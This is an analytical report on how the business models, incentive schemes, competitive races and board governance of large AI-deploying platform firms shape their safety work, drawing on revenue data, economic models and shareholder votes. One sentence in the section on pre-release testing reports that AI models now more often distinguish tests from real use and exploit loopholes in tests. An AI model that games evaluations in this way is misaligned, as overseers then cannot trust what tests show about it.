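# Corporate incentives and the safety commitments of large platform firms that deploy AI

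## The firms, how they earn money, and what their safety work is

A platform firm connects very large numbers of users, advertisers, developers or business customers through its products, and builds artificial intelligence (AI) into those products. The best known are Alphabet (the owner of Google and YouTube), Meta (Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp), Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, along with X and its sister company xAI, and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, resemble them in some ways, but they started out selling access to AI models and had no older advertising, retail or phone business.

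Deployed AI is AI already in use by the public or by customers. It includes visible products, such as chatbots and image generators, and models that people seldom notice, which order feeds, choose advertisements or screen advertisements for fraud. Safety work means testing, restricting, monitoring and correcting these systems to reduce harm to users and others. It takes money and staff time, and sometimes makes a product less popular. The company that pays for this work also collects the income from the product, so regulators, researchers and some of the firms' own employees ask whether how a company makes money affects how careful it is.

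Part of the worry is about externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people other than those who decide on them. When a platform shows a fraudulent advertisement, for example, it earns the fee, while the person who loses their savings had no part in the decision to show it. Platforms also serve several groups at once. Amazon (2026) lists its customers as "consumers, sellers, developers, enterprises, content creators, advertisers, and employees", and a rule that protects one of these groups can easily harm another.

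### Who pays

Five of the firms publish a usable breakdown of their revenue. The percentages in the table are calculated from the latest full-year figures in Meta (2026), Alphabet, Microsoft (2026), Amazon's *Segment Information* and Apple (2026).

| Firm and financial year | Revenue | Main sources, as shares of revenue | Where people meet its AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | $201.0bn | Advertising 98% | Meta AI assistant in its messaging and social apps; feed ranking; choice of ads |
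| Alphabet, 2025 | $402.8bn | Advertising 73%; cloud 15%; subscriptions, platforms and devices 12% | Gemini app; AI answers in Google Search; YouTube recommendations |
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | $331.8bn | Server products and cloud 39%; Microsoft 365 for businesses 31%; search advertising 5% | Copilot assistants in office software, search and programming tools |
| Amazon, 2025 | $716.9bn | Online stores 38%; services to outside sellers 24%; cloud 18%; advertising 10%; subscriptions 7% | Alexa; shopping assistant; models that business customers rent |
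| Apple, year to September 2026 | $479bn | Devices 74%; services 26% | Siri and other features on its phones and computers |

Meta comes closest to a pure advertising business, and its accounts show clearly how use turns into revenue. Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown times the average price per ad. In 2025 Meta showed 12% more ads at a 9% higher average price, so its advertising revenue grew by 22%. AI can raise both numbers, since a better-ranked feed keeps people scrolling past more ads and better targeting raises what advertisers will pay. In the last quarter the number of ads rose by 18% while daily users rose by only 7%, to 3.58 billion, so the average user saw roughly a tenth more ads than a year before. Longer visits or more ads per visit could explain the increase, but Meta does not report the two separately. It also does not report any separate income from AI, although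 it expects capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, much of it for AI.

In the same document, Meta lists risks to its results that include its reliance on advertising, its ability to keep up engagement, and its own safety and advertising-review efforts. Lawyers make such lists as broad as they can, so the wording is weak evidence, but Meta does tell investors that enforcement can affect its results.

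Alphabet also earns most of its money from advertising, though advertising's share of revenue fell from 77% in 2023 to 73% in 2025 because Google Cloud grew faster. In 2025, ad income from Google Search rose 13%, while income from ads on other companies' sites fell 2%. PPC Land (2026), a trade outlet for online marketing, links the pressure on those sites to AI features that keep users on Google's own pages. It also reports that the Gemini app has 750 million users. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the app earns, because Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* places Google One, the subscription through which Google has sold paid Gemini plans, in the same segment as Search, YouTube and Pixel phones.

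Microsoft's paying customers are usually employers. GeekWire (2026) calculates that two business lines, server and cloud products and Microsoft 365 for businesses, supplied 90% of the year's growth, and judges that Microsoft has been most successful at charging for AI in those lines. But Microsoft uses the Copilot name for products that different customers pay for. It counts Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, with its business subscriptions, and the consumer chatbot Copilot under search advertising, with Bing. The teams working on these two products may therefore face rather different pressures.

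Amazon fits none of the usual categories, since most of its revenue comes from retail. Its cloud division, AWS, brought in only 18% of revenue in 2025 but 57% of operating income. Advertising brought in a tenth of revenue, but Amazon doesn't report its profit separately, so it may influence Amazon's decisions more than its share of revenue suggests. For the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported growth of 36.7% at AWS and 26% in advertising, and an AI business with a run rate (recent sales scaled up to a year) above $25 billion.

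Apple's services brought in $123.3 billion over the fiscal year, with $91.7 billion in the nine months to June, according to the quarterly report from Apple (2026), and $31.6 billion in the final quarter, according to TheWrap's *Apple Services Hit All-Time High of Over $31 Billion*. Services include app sales, storage, media subscriptions and some advertising. Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, presented the new Siri AI alongside the new phones in the season's line-up, and for now its commercial purpose seems to be to make the devices worth buying. None of the five firms gets most of its income from consumer subscriptions, which matters when people propose subscriptions as a remedy for the faults of advertising.

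The remaining firms are harder to classify. X sells advertising and paid accounts, and xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions inside X. ByteDance is privately held and publishes no full annual report. It built its business on the recommendation feeds of the video apps Douyin and TikTok, where it sells advertising and, increasingly, goods. It also runs the chatbot Doubao. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, earns more from games and other paid digital services than from advertising. Alibaba is mainly an online retailer with a large cloud business, and it develops the Qwen family of AI models.

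### One feature, from proposal to correction

Suppose a company with a messaging app wants its chatbot to remember what each user has told it and to message users who have been silent for a few days. Firms divide the work differently, but most go through steps like these.

The product team (the managers, designers and engineers responsible for the chatbot) writes the proposal and sets a target. The target is often an engagement metric, which measures how much people use a product, for example by time spent, clicks or return visits. Here it might be the share of users who come back within a week. Unless someone also adds a measure of harm at this stage, such as the number of users who ask the chatbot to stop, later tests will measure little besides how well the feature draws people back.

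Policy staff then write the rules, and lawyers check them against the law on privacy, children and consumer protection. The rules cover, for example, whether the chatbot may mention a bereavement that the user brought up last month, whether it may flirt, and what it should do if the user is fourteen or talks about suicide. A general principle such as "avoid harm" is of little use to the people who must apply it, so the rules grow into long guidelines with examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers.

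Engineers on the product team or in a central AI laboratory control the next step, training. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, and nothing in that stage reflects the company's rules. The engineers then train it further on sample answers and have paid raters pick the better of two answers under the guidelines. A second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the engineers adjust the chatbot so that the second model scores its answers higher. The chatbot thus learns the rules only through the examples and ratings, and it may go wrong in situations that neither covered. If the engineers also use signals from users, such as approving clicks or return visits, training moves the chatbot's answers towards what users like, whether or not the policy staff would approve. Two cheaper controls supplement training. Standing instructions accompany every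 conversation, and smaller models called classifiers check messages for forbidden content.

Red-teaming is an attempt to make the system misbehave. Testers, some on the company's safety staff and some contractors, pose as a child or a person in crisis, or try to talk the chatbot out of its instructions over a long exchange. They record the failures, engineers fix what they can, and the testers try again. A red team has only days or weeks, so it may miss harm that a chatbot with a memory causes over months. Tests before release have also become less reliable in general. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI safety research with guidance from over 100 experts, report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

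The product next goes through launch review, an internal check it must pass before release. Privacy, legal, policy and security reviewers read the test results and approve the feature, attach conditions or object. If they object, the product team can usually appeal to a more senior executive, and the most senior executive is responsible for revenue as well as safety. Some companies have dual-class shares, which give some holders, usually founders, more votes per share. At Meta and Alphabet, this makes it hard for outside shareholders to overrule the company's leaders.

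A firm may also check its most capable models under a frontier safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Because these checks look for dangerous capabilities, a chatbot that sends too many friendly messages to a lonely user would pass them. When the firm releases a model, it may publish a model card, which describes the model's tests, limits and risks.

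A firm usually releases a new feature to a small share of users first, and the product team compares them with users who do not have it. Product managers track return visits. An integrity team, the staff who detect and reduce abuse, fraud and harmful content on a platform, monitors complaints and the classifiers and decides how strict the filter should be. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will catch 90, miss 10 and flag about 10,000 harmless conversations. A stricter setting catches more harmful conversations but also interrupts more users, and some of them leave. A company can limit the resulting loss of income in advance with a revenue guardrail, an internal cap on how much safety enforcement may cost it.

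Complaints from users, parents, journalists and regulators mostly arrive through support staff, the policy team or the lawyers. The quickest fix is to add a line to the model's standing instructions, while retraining takes longer. Switching the feature off for teenagers, or for everyone, loses the return visits it was built to generate. Integrity staff can recommend any of these fixes, but they normally need the product team's engineers to carry them out.

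The product team usually controls the target, the pace of release and the repairs, and has a large influence on training. Policy and legal staff control the wording of the rules and have some say in the launch review, while integrity staff control detection. This division of control varies with the business. When a company rents out a model through its cloud, the customer writes many of the chatbot's rules and hears the complaints first. When a phone maker runs the model on the phone itself, its staff see fewer conversations, which helps protect privacy but makes monitoring harder.

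Procedures don't cover every situation. An engineer who notices an odd test result the night before a launch can ignore it without leaving any record. Whether the engineer reports it depends on safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that shape how staff treat a risk when nobody is checking.

### Promises, procedures and products

Arguments about a company's safety record often confuse what it promises, what it does internally and what its products do. Suppose the company with the messaging app announces that its chatbot will never write first to a child. If no law requires this, the announcement is a voluntary commitment, like the pledges that several of these firms made at the White House in 2023 and 2026. Internal process includes whether the company added the promise to its raters' guidelines and whether a reviewer could have delayed the launch over it. Product behavior is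 whether the chatbot writes first to a child's account, which an outsider can check with a test account and without the company's help.

A firm's promises, its practices and their results each need separate evidence, because a careful team may release a filter that fails and a careless one may be lucky for years. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. They add that most risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have started to turn some practices into legal requirements. These frameworks are promises, and counting them does not show whether anyone inside those companies has ever delayed a product because of one. A framework for dangerous capabilities also has little bearing on a fraudulent advertisement or a feed that a teenager cannot stop using.

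The quality of the evidence on these questions varies a great deal from firm to firm. Economic theory offers predictions about all of them. Companies publish their own accounts, charters, safety frameworks and model cards, and choose the wording. Current and former staff give interviews and testimony, outside researchers run experiments and test products, and courts and regulators impose penalties. Internal documents mostly come out through leaks or through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which a party must hand them over. Meta has gone through more of both than its rivals, so the public record on it is fuller. That record is probably also harsher than a random sample of Meta's files would be, because plaintiffs pick out the documents that help their case. In January 2026, Meta warned investors of further trials that year over harm to young people. The shorter record on Apple, Microsoft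 or Amazon is not evidence that they behave better. Chinese courts have no equivalent of broad American discovery, and documents from Tencent and Alibaba seldom surface. ByteDance is a partial exception, because American states have sued TikTok.

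## What economic theory predicts

Suppose a firm is about to release a chatbot and must decide how much to spend on making it safe. Call that amount s. The firm expects revenue of R(s), which may rise or fall with safety spending, and a chance p(s) that the chatbot does a harm of size H. More spending lowers that chance. The firm bears only a share λ of the harm, through fines, damages and lost customers, and the rest falls on other people. If it cares only about profit, it chooses s to maximise

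R(s) − s − λp(s)H

One more dollar of safety spending costs the firm a dollar. It also changes revenue by R′(s) and reduces the firm's expected loss by −λp′(s)H, a positive number because p falls as s rises. The firm therefore goes on spending until

−λp′(s)H = 1 − R′(s)

In theory, a firm spends on safety until the loss prevented by the last dollar equals that dollar's net cost, which is the dollar adjusted for its effect on revenue. If even the first dollar prevents less loss than its net cost, the firm spends nothing.

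### An invented example

Suppose p(s) = 0.2e^(−s/10), with s in millions of dollars, and H = $500 million. The risk is 20% without any safety work, and each additional $6.9 million spent on safety halves it. The condition becomes 10λe^(−s/10) = 1 − R′, so the firm spends s = 10 ln(10λ/(1 − R′)), or nothing if that number is negative.

| The firm's situation | λ | R′ | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Expected harm |
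|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears a fifth of the harm; safety leaves revenue unchanged | 0.2 | 0 | $6.9m | 10% | $50m |
| Bears all of the harm | 1 | 0 | $23.0m | 2% | $10m |
| Bears a fifth; each safety dollar also loses a dollar of engagement revenue | 0.2 | −1 | $0 | 20% | $100m |
| Bears a fifth; trust earns back 50 cents of each safety dollar | 0.2 | 0.5 | $13.9m | 5% | $25m |
| Bears all of the harm; each safety dollar also loses a dollar of revenue | 1 | −1 | $16.1m | 4% | $20m |

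The firm that bears a fifth of the harm stops spending on safety at $6.9 million. Spending another $16.1 million would cut the expected harm by $40 million, but the firm would save only $8 million. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the usual benchmark from the economics of accident law, which is precaution up to the point where its marginal cost equals its marginal benefit to society. In this example, a firm reaches the benchmark when it bears the whole harm and its revenue doesn't depend on safety.

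Only the ratio λ/(1 − R′) matters here, where λ is the firm's share of the harm and R′ is the extra revenue it earns from users for each dollar it spends on safety. If that extra revenue is 50 cents, the effect is the same as doubling the firm's share of the harm, so it makes sense to consider business models and legal penalties together.

λ might be well below 1 for several reasons. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, that many victims are not buyers, and that some harms, such as a loss of trust in online sources, are too diffuse to blame on one company. Trout adds that firms may lack the assets to pay for the damage or may expect a government rescue.

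The formula also assumes that the firm knows its own risk. Askell and colleagues doubt this, since even people who understand a neural network's technical details struggle to predict its failures. In the example, suppose managers believe the risk starts at 10% when it really starts at 20%. They would expect the first dollar spent on safety to save exactly one dollar, so they would spend nothing. Honest optimism would thus reduce safety spending as much as losing a dollar of engagement revenue for every dollar spent on safety, and an outsider who saw only the budget could not tell which was the cause.

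Finally, the formula includes only the profit motive. Askell and colleagues make the same simplification and call it a kind of worst case, because employees and executives who care about other people will mostly push for more safety.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

The discussion so far has treated the firm as one person, but an executive who sincerely wants a safe chatbot has to rely on employees to deliver it, and may pay or promote them by results. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed why rewarding results can go wrong even when the employer wants the right things. Their opening example is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expect teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills that the tests cover.

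In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides time between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. The worker is willing to work up to some limit without a bonus. If the employer pays even a small bonus for the measured task, an hour on that task earns more than an hour on the other, so the worker spends every hour on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the job is worthless if the unmeasured task is neglected entirely, as when a builder finishes a house on time but badly. The best bonus is then zero, because a worker on a fixed wage has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the employer asks.

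When the unmeasured task is useful but not vital, the employer should usually weaken the bonus without abolishing it. The optimal bonus in their teaching example is proportional to

B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ shows how far effort on one task makes the other more costly for the worker, and C₂₂ how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more costly as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for attention, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should shrink. If they help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should grow.

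A chatbot team fits this theory fairly well. Return visits appear on a dashboard within days, but nothing records a crisis that careful testing prevented. An engineer whose promotion depends on return visits will tend to spend less time on testing. The same logic may apply to the chatbot itself if engineers train it on signals like return visits. Researchers have tested this possibility in simulated markets.

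Holmstrom and Milgrom derive two remedies. The first is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to a second worker, and pay strong bonuses only to the first. Firms do something similar when they separate integrity teams from product teams, but the bonuses of the engineers who carry out the repairs may still depend on return visits. The second remedy, for tasks where performance is hard to reward, is to restrict the activities that compete with them, for example by barring feature launches until safety tests are complete. A revenue guardrail such as Meta's is also a restriction, but it limits safety work rather than the pursuit of revenue.

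Holmstrom and Milgrom's extreme result of a zero bonus does not carry over, because a chatbot can still earn money without safety work. Integrity teams also measure part of their work. More importantly, the employer in their model wants both tasks done because it receives the benefit of both. A firm that bears a fifth of the harm wants less safety than society does, and its bonus scheme may then produce even less than the firm wants. Higher fines would make executives want more safety, but engineers would still respond to the bonus scheme.

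### Racing a rival

Competition can make a careful firm careless if customers or investors reward whoever arrives first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of this in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. In the model, several developers compete to build a transformative AI system. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. Enmity, e, measures how much the developers mind losing, from 0, where a rival's safe victory is as good as one's own, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

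If competitors know each other's capabilities, disaster is most likely when the leader is only slightly ahead and the enmity between rivals is high. If the leader wins with safety level S, the runner-up's payoff is (1 − e)S, where e is the level of enmity, so the runner-up would cut its own safety to that level to win. A leader whose capability is ahead by Δ can therefore win with a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety level to 0.6.

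Askell and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI at the time, apply this reasoning to companies and call the result a collective action problem. If every firm cuts its testing by a month, they release their products in the same order as before, but the products are riskier. They concede that late entrants often do better than pioneers, because they can copy the research and learn from the pioneers' mistakes, and that AI development may have no finish line. They also ask why drug companies, which certainly gain from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces make unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them.

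*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this kind of penalty in a race model. Firms share the market's benefit in proportion to their speed, but a firm that skips precautions may be found out and earn nothing. For example, if skipping precautions doubles a firm's speed, the firm takes two thirds of the benefit against a careful rival, instead of the half it would get at equal speed. Ignoring the cost of the precautions and the final prize, the firm can expect to earn more by skipping them in any round where the chance of exposure is below one in four. The chance can easily be that low when harms develop slowly and in private.

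In newer models, firms can speed up or slow down in response to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Once the leading firm's capability passes what safety knowledge can handle, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end both their profits. Two equally advanced firms earn more by keeping pace with safety knowledge than by racing forever if the effective annual risk exceeds (1 − g)G, where G is the annual rate at which their profits grow when both race. With g at one half and profit growth of 20% a year, the threshold is 10% a year. Of racing and lasting restraint, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, only restraint is when it is high, and both are possible in between. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide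 progress until they release a product.

Fudenberg and Koh had catastrophes in mind, and their assumption that all firms would share in a disaster does not fit ordinary harms from deployed AI well. A scam advertisement on one platform does not end the profits of another. By their logic, firms have little selfish reason to hold back together to prevent such harms, though some harms damage the whole industry's reputation.

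People may not weigh risk as carefully as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. The experiment did not find the expected difference between risk levels, and participants' attitudes to risk did not explain their choices. Falling behind did seem to matter, as did the opponent's behaviour and the participant's own early choices. Executives, who have lawyers and a board, may behave differently from participants in a game, but the result fits Armstrong's runner-up better than Fudenberg and Koh's calculating firms.

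### Advertising or subscription

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) makes a theoretical case for preferring subscriptions to advertising. In the model, a platform offers entertainment mixed with ads, and each ad gives users a hint about whether a product suits them. Sophisticated users read the hint correctly, while naive users underestimate how often an ad makes an unsuitable product look good.

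To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a product suits 30 users in 100, and its ad impresses 24 of those 30 and 28 of the other 70. A sophisticated user who likes the ad concludes that the product has a 46% chance of suiting her (24 out of 52), while a completely naive user is certain that it will. Ads therefore raise demand most among the people they mislead, and the platform earns most by showing those people many ads. In the simplest version of the model, sophisticated users find the free service not worth using and leave. They are still worse off, because the inflated demand lets the seller charge everyone more for the product. If the platform can offer several plans, it shows naive users the ads and charges sophisticated users a fee.

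In the model, competition does not solve this problem. Ads make identical products seem different, so sellers compete less on price. Naive users also overvalue ads when choosing between platforms. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a tax on digital advertising revenue can help, and that the problem shrinks if naive users learn from disappointing purchases.

The results depend on the naive users. Acemoglu and colleagues show that ads that only annoy people do not produce these results, and they cite a nine-year experiment on Facebook in which the median user's dislike of ads came to less than 10% of the benefit of using the platform. Their model also fixes the time each user spends there, so it does not cover the usual complaint that advertising rewards platforms for keeping people online. It does not cover AI safety either, and applying it to safety requires using R′. If a safer feed or chatbot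 means fewer visits or fewer profitable ads, then R′ is negative under advertising. Under a flat subscription, extra messages use computing power without adding revenue, so the provider has less reason to prolong a conversation. However, the provider still wants users to renew, and a lonely person who is attached to a chatbot has a good reason to do so.

Economists have begun to model AI assistants as companies have started to put ads in them. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, note that OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and by the end of August reported annualized ad revenue of $1 billion. In their model, a single provider chooses the quality, number of ads and price of each plan. A better assistant understands more of what the user wants, which makes its ads more valuable, but the ads make its answers less useful. Advertising can pay for a decent service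 for people who would otherwise get none. The provider also makes its middle plans worse than it would without ads, so that it can charge premium users more for an unchanged service. A moderate cap on ads can leave users better off than either a ban or no limit.

According to *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a provider should show a free user an ad with an answer only when the immediate income exceeds the long-run value of an ad-free answer, which makes the user more likely to return and eventually subscribe. In the paper's simulations, providers with many ads earn more at first but lose users, and removing the ads later does not recover what they lost. Competition pushes providers towards fewer ads.

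Acemoglu and colleagues found that competition offers little protection. Their model differs from that of Zhang and colleagues mainly in what users are assumed to notice. Zhang and colleagues assume that users grow tired of ads and eventually leave, while naive users in the Acemoglu model mistake misleading ads for useful information. Both assumptions could be right for different features. Competition should discourage a banner that interrupts the answer much more than a recommendation that a sponsor has quietly influenced.

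### Why a large incumbent might be careful

The models so far mostly suggest too little safety, but a company such as Microsoft or Alphabet differs in important ways from the firm in them. It can pay for the harm it does. A start-up with $50 million that is fully liable for the $500 million harm in the example can lose at most a tenth of that sum, and at λ = 0.1 the formula gives no safety spending. Courts can collect the entire amount from Alphabet, so full legal liability works much better on Alphabet than on the start-up.

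A large firm also risks damage to a brand that covers many products. If an incident costs the firm in the example another $100 million in lost goodwill, on top of the $100 million it already bears, its safety spending doubles to $13.9 million. According to Askell and colleagues, customers in a good market who learn about safety should avoid unsafe products or pay less for them, and a firm that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for decades should take their reaction into account. Trout finds that market pressure supplements liability best for accidents that hurt a product's own users and for small risks.

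Scale also raises the return on safety spending. A classifier that works equally well in five products, each with the risk in the example, prevents five times as much expected harm for the same money. The firm that bears a fifth of the harm would then spend $23 million and leave each product with a 2% risk, as if it had one product and bore all the harm. A start-up with one product doesn't have this advantage. In the race models, a large firm with a comfortable lead can also take more care.

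Business customers may add the most pressure to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that rents an AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies with a booking chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agencies lose reputation and face penalties. They will therefore pay more for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to invest even though nobody blames it directly. The return on this investment grows with the number of customers, and with enough of them the provider may do all of the safety training itself.

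In the same model, the provider's incentive to invest in safety is limited because it has to bargain over its fee and keeps only part of the value that its safety work creates. If it keeps half and charges by subscription, and its training data transfers imperfectly to the customers' tasks (Tsoy's parameter ρ at one half), it collects roughly a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit, as long as the customers still do some training of their own. The incentive also covers only the kinds of safety that customers will pay for, such as those that travel agencies want in a booking chatbot. Tsoy limits the model to everyday errors and excludes catastrophes, and his main measure of welfare does not count the harm that accidents do to consumers.

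The argument from brands and scale has similar gaps. A brand suffers only if people connect the harm with the company, and someone who loses savings to a fake investment ad may blame only the fraudster. One firm's mistake can also damage the whole industry's reputation, which is why Trout compares a serious AI accident to Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979. A firm can spread the cost of a safety tool over many products only if the tool works in all of them, and a filter for office documents may be little use in a companion chatbot for teenagers. A large firm's mistakes can also reach billions of users. I expect incumbents to be most careful where an identifiable customer can sue them or leave, which describes Microsoft's office software better than Meta's feeds.

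### Five predictions

The models lead to predictions that evidence about the firms could confirm or refute.

1. A firm corrects harms that its paying customers notice sooner than equally serious harms to anyone else. If Microsoft repaired similar faults equally fast in its business and consumer Copilots, that would count against the prediction.

2. Safety spending rises when a firm expects to bear more of a future harm, and it rises for that kind of harm in particular. A fine for past conduct should change little, however large it is, if the next offence would cost the firm no more than before.

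3. Employees with engagement targets delay or weaken safety fixes that lower those numbers, even where senior executives say they want the fixes. The effect should be smaller where someone outside the product team can block a launch. If such a veto made no difference, the measured-task problem would explain little.

4. Firms shorten their tests or loosen their promises after a rival overtakes them, and firms with a clear lead do so less. Settlement clauses that tie a firm's duties to its competitors' conduct would fit this pattern. Leaders and laggards that tested equally long would not.

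5. Assistants that earn money from ads do worse than paid ones on harms that grow with use, such as a chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking, and on biased recommendations. For harms that subscribers do not notice either, the two should differ little. If the paid version of an assistant turned out to be just as clingy as the free one, advertising would deserve less of the blame than its critics give it.

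## Governance documents: who can stop or change a product

Outside the product team, the board of directors formally has the highest power to veto a product. Under Delaware law, which governs Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, the board directs the business and can order managers to delay or withdraw any product. Boards rarely do this themselves. They hire a chief executive, who delegates launch decisions, and they keep the power to dismiss the chief executive. The board's veto therefore has little force if the chief executive can dismiss the board.

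### Who controls the votes

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, can stop or change a product. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a company sends shareholders before its annual meeting, reports that he has 60.8% of the votes. He owns about 13% of the shares, but nearly all of his are Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares that other investors hold carry one. All directors stand for election every year, so he could replace the entire board at the next meeting.

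Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes, but neither does alone. Page has 27.4% and Brin 25.3%, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings by the data vendor sec-api. Sundar Pichai is chief executive, and an independent director, John Hennessy, chairs the board. At Meta, by contrast, Zuckerberg is founder, chief executive and chairman.

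Microsoft, Amazon and Apple have one vote per share and no controlling shareholder. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, has less than a tenth of its votes. Investors in these companies could replace a board that ignored them, but only if enough of them agreed to do so.

Among the Chinese firms, Tencent gives each ordinary share one vote, while a partnership of senior managers nominates most of Alibaba's directors. ByteDance publishes no proxy statement because it is private. All three face a veto that American firms do not, because a company in China must register a public chatbot with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment.

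### What shareholders asked for

Shareholders in American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals ask for a report or a change of policy, and the board can usually refuse even if a majority votes in favour. The table gives the 2026 results for proposals on AI, child safety and voting rights. The figures for Meta are calculated from the totals in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The last column leaves out Zuckerberg's votes at Meta and all Class B votes at Alphabet, assuming these holders voted with the board.

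| Proposal | Vote in favour | Estimate without those votes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: report on the data used for AI | 10% | 33% |
| Meta: privacy assessment of chatbot conversations used for ads and content | 7% | 21% |
| Meta: report on tying executive pay to child safety | 3% | 11% |
| Meta: one vote per share | 26% | 85% |
| Alphabet: report on the data used for AI | 12% | 38% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9% | 29% |
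| Alphabet: AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | 4% | 12% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31% | 96% |

The founders' votes decided the result on voting rights at both companies. The AI proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes against them, since most outside investors also opposed them. Apple has no founder with special shares, and a proposal there for a report on its use of AI won 37.5% of the vote in February 2024, about the same share as the data proposal won among Alphabet's outside investors.

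The investors behind Meta's pay proposal calculate that earlier child-safety proposals did better, winning 53.8% of the votes outside management's control in 2023 and 59.1% in 2024. The 2026 proposal was about executives' pay, and many investors who want more information about harm to children may not want to design a bonus scheme. Support for other social proposals at Meta also seems to have fallen. ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026), a letter from investors campaigning against hate on the platform, puts the independent vote for a 2025 human-rights proposal at more than 46%. In 2026, a proposal on antisemitism and hate won about 21% of the outside vote, by the method used in the table.

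Outside investors also have little power over individual directors. At Meta, John Elkann, who sits on the committee that chooses directors and sets executive pay, kept his seat even though about 55% of the votes other than Mark Zuckerberg's went against him. That estimate assumes Zuckerberg voted for all of the board's candidates. At Alphabet, John Hennessy won 85% of all votes, but only an estimated 54% when Class B shares are excluded.

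Even if a proposal in the table had passed, it would not have stopped a product. To do that, investors would have to replace directors, which they cannot do at Meta or Alphabet without the founders' votes.

### What the boards oversee

Meta's board gives most of the work on AI risk to its audit and privacy committee. The committee's duties include "product compliance", which covers generative AI, cybersecurity, young people's well-being and the integrity of the platform. It also oversees the accounts, tax, the internal auditors, major lawsuits and environmental policy. Meta created the committee in June 2025 by merging the work of two earlier committees, one of which had dealt only with privacy and product compliance. The new committee met five times that year. A separate risk and strategy committee, which advises on balancing growth against risk, met twice.

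The committee's listed duties are to oversee and review, and don't include approving launches. Its position is strongest on privacy because of an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator. The order sets standards for the committee's members and requires an outside assessor to review Meta's privacy programme every two years. No comparable order covers the safety of Meta's chatbots.

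All members of these committees are independent under the stock exchange's rules, although Meta discloses that six independent directors are executives of companies that buy its advertising. The board concluded that these ordinary purchases do not affect the directors' judgement. That may well be right, but a director whose company depends on Meta's ads has at least some reason to care how well they work.

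The board also controls pay. Zuckerberg receives a salary of $1 and no bonus, so his financial interest lies in his shares. Other executives' bonuses depend on how the committee judges performance against four company priorities, including progress on "societal issues related to our business". These bonuses are closer to the weak incentives that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend than a bonus for return visits would be. But most of the executives' pay is in shares, and the board gives no separate weight to child safety. Microsoft, by contrast, has tied part of its senior executives' pay to security.

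Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) says the committee oversees the main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and that all its members are independent. It met once in 2025. When a Canadian church pension plan asked Alphabet to write AI oversight into the Audit Committee's charter, the board cited the new committee as a reason to refuse. The plan argued in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* that the change would assure shareholders that the board oversees AI risks. A written duty would also make it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't responsible for AI.

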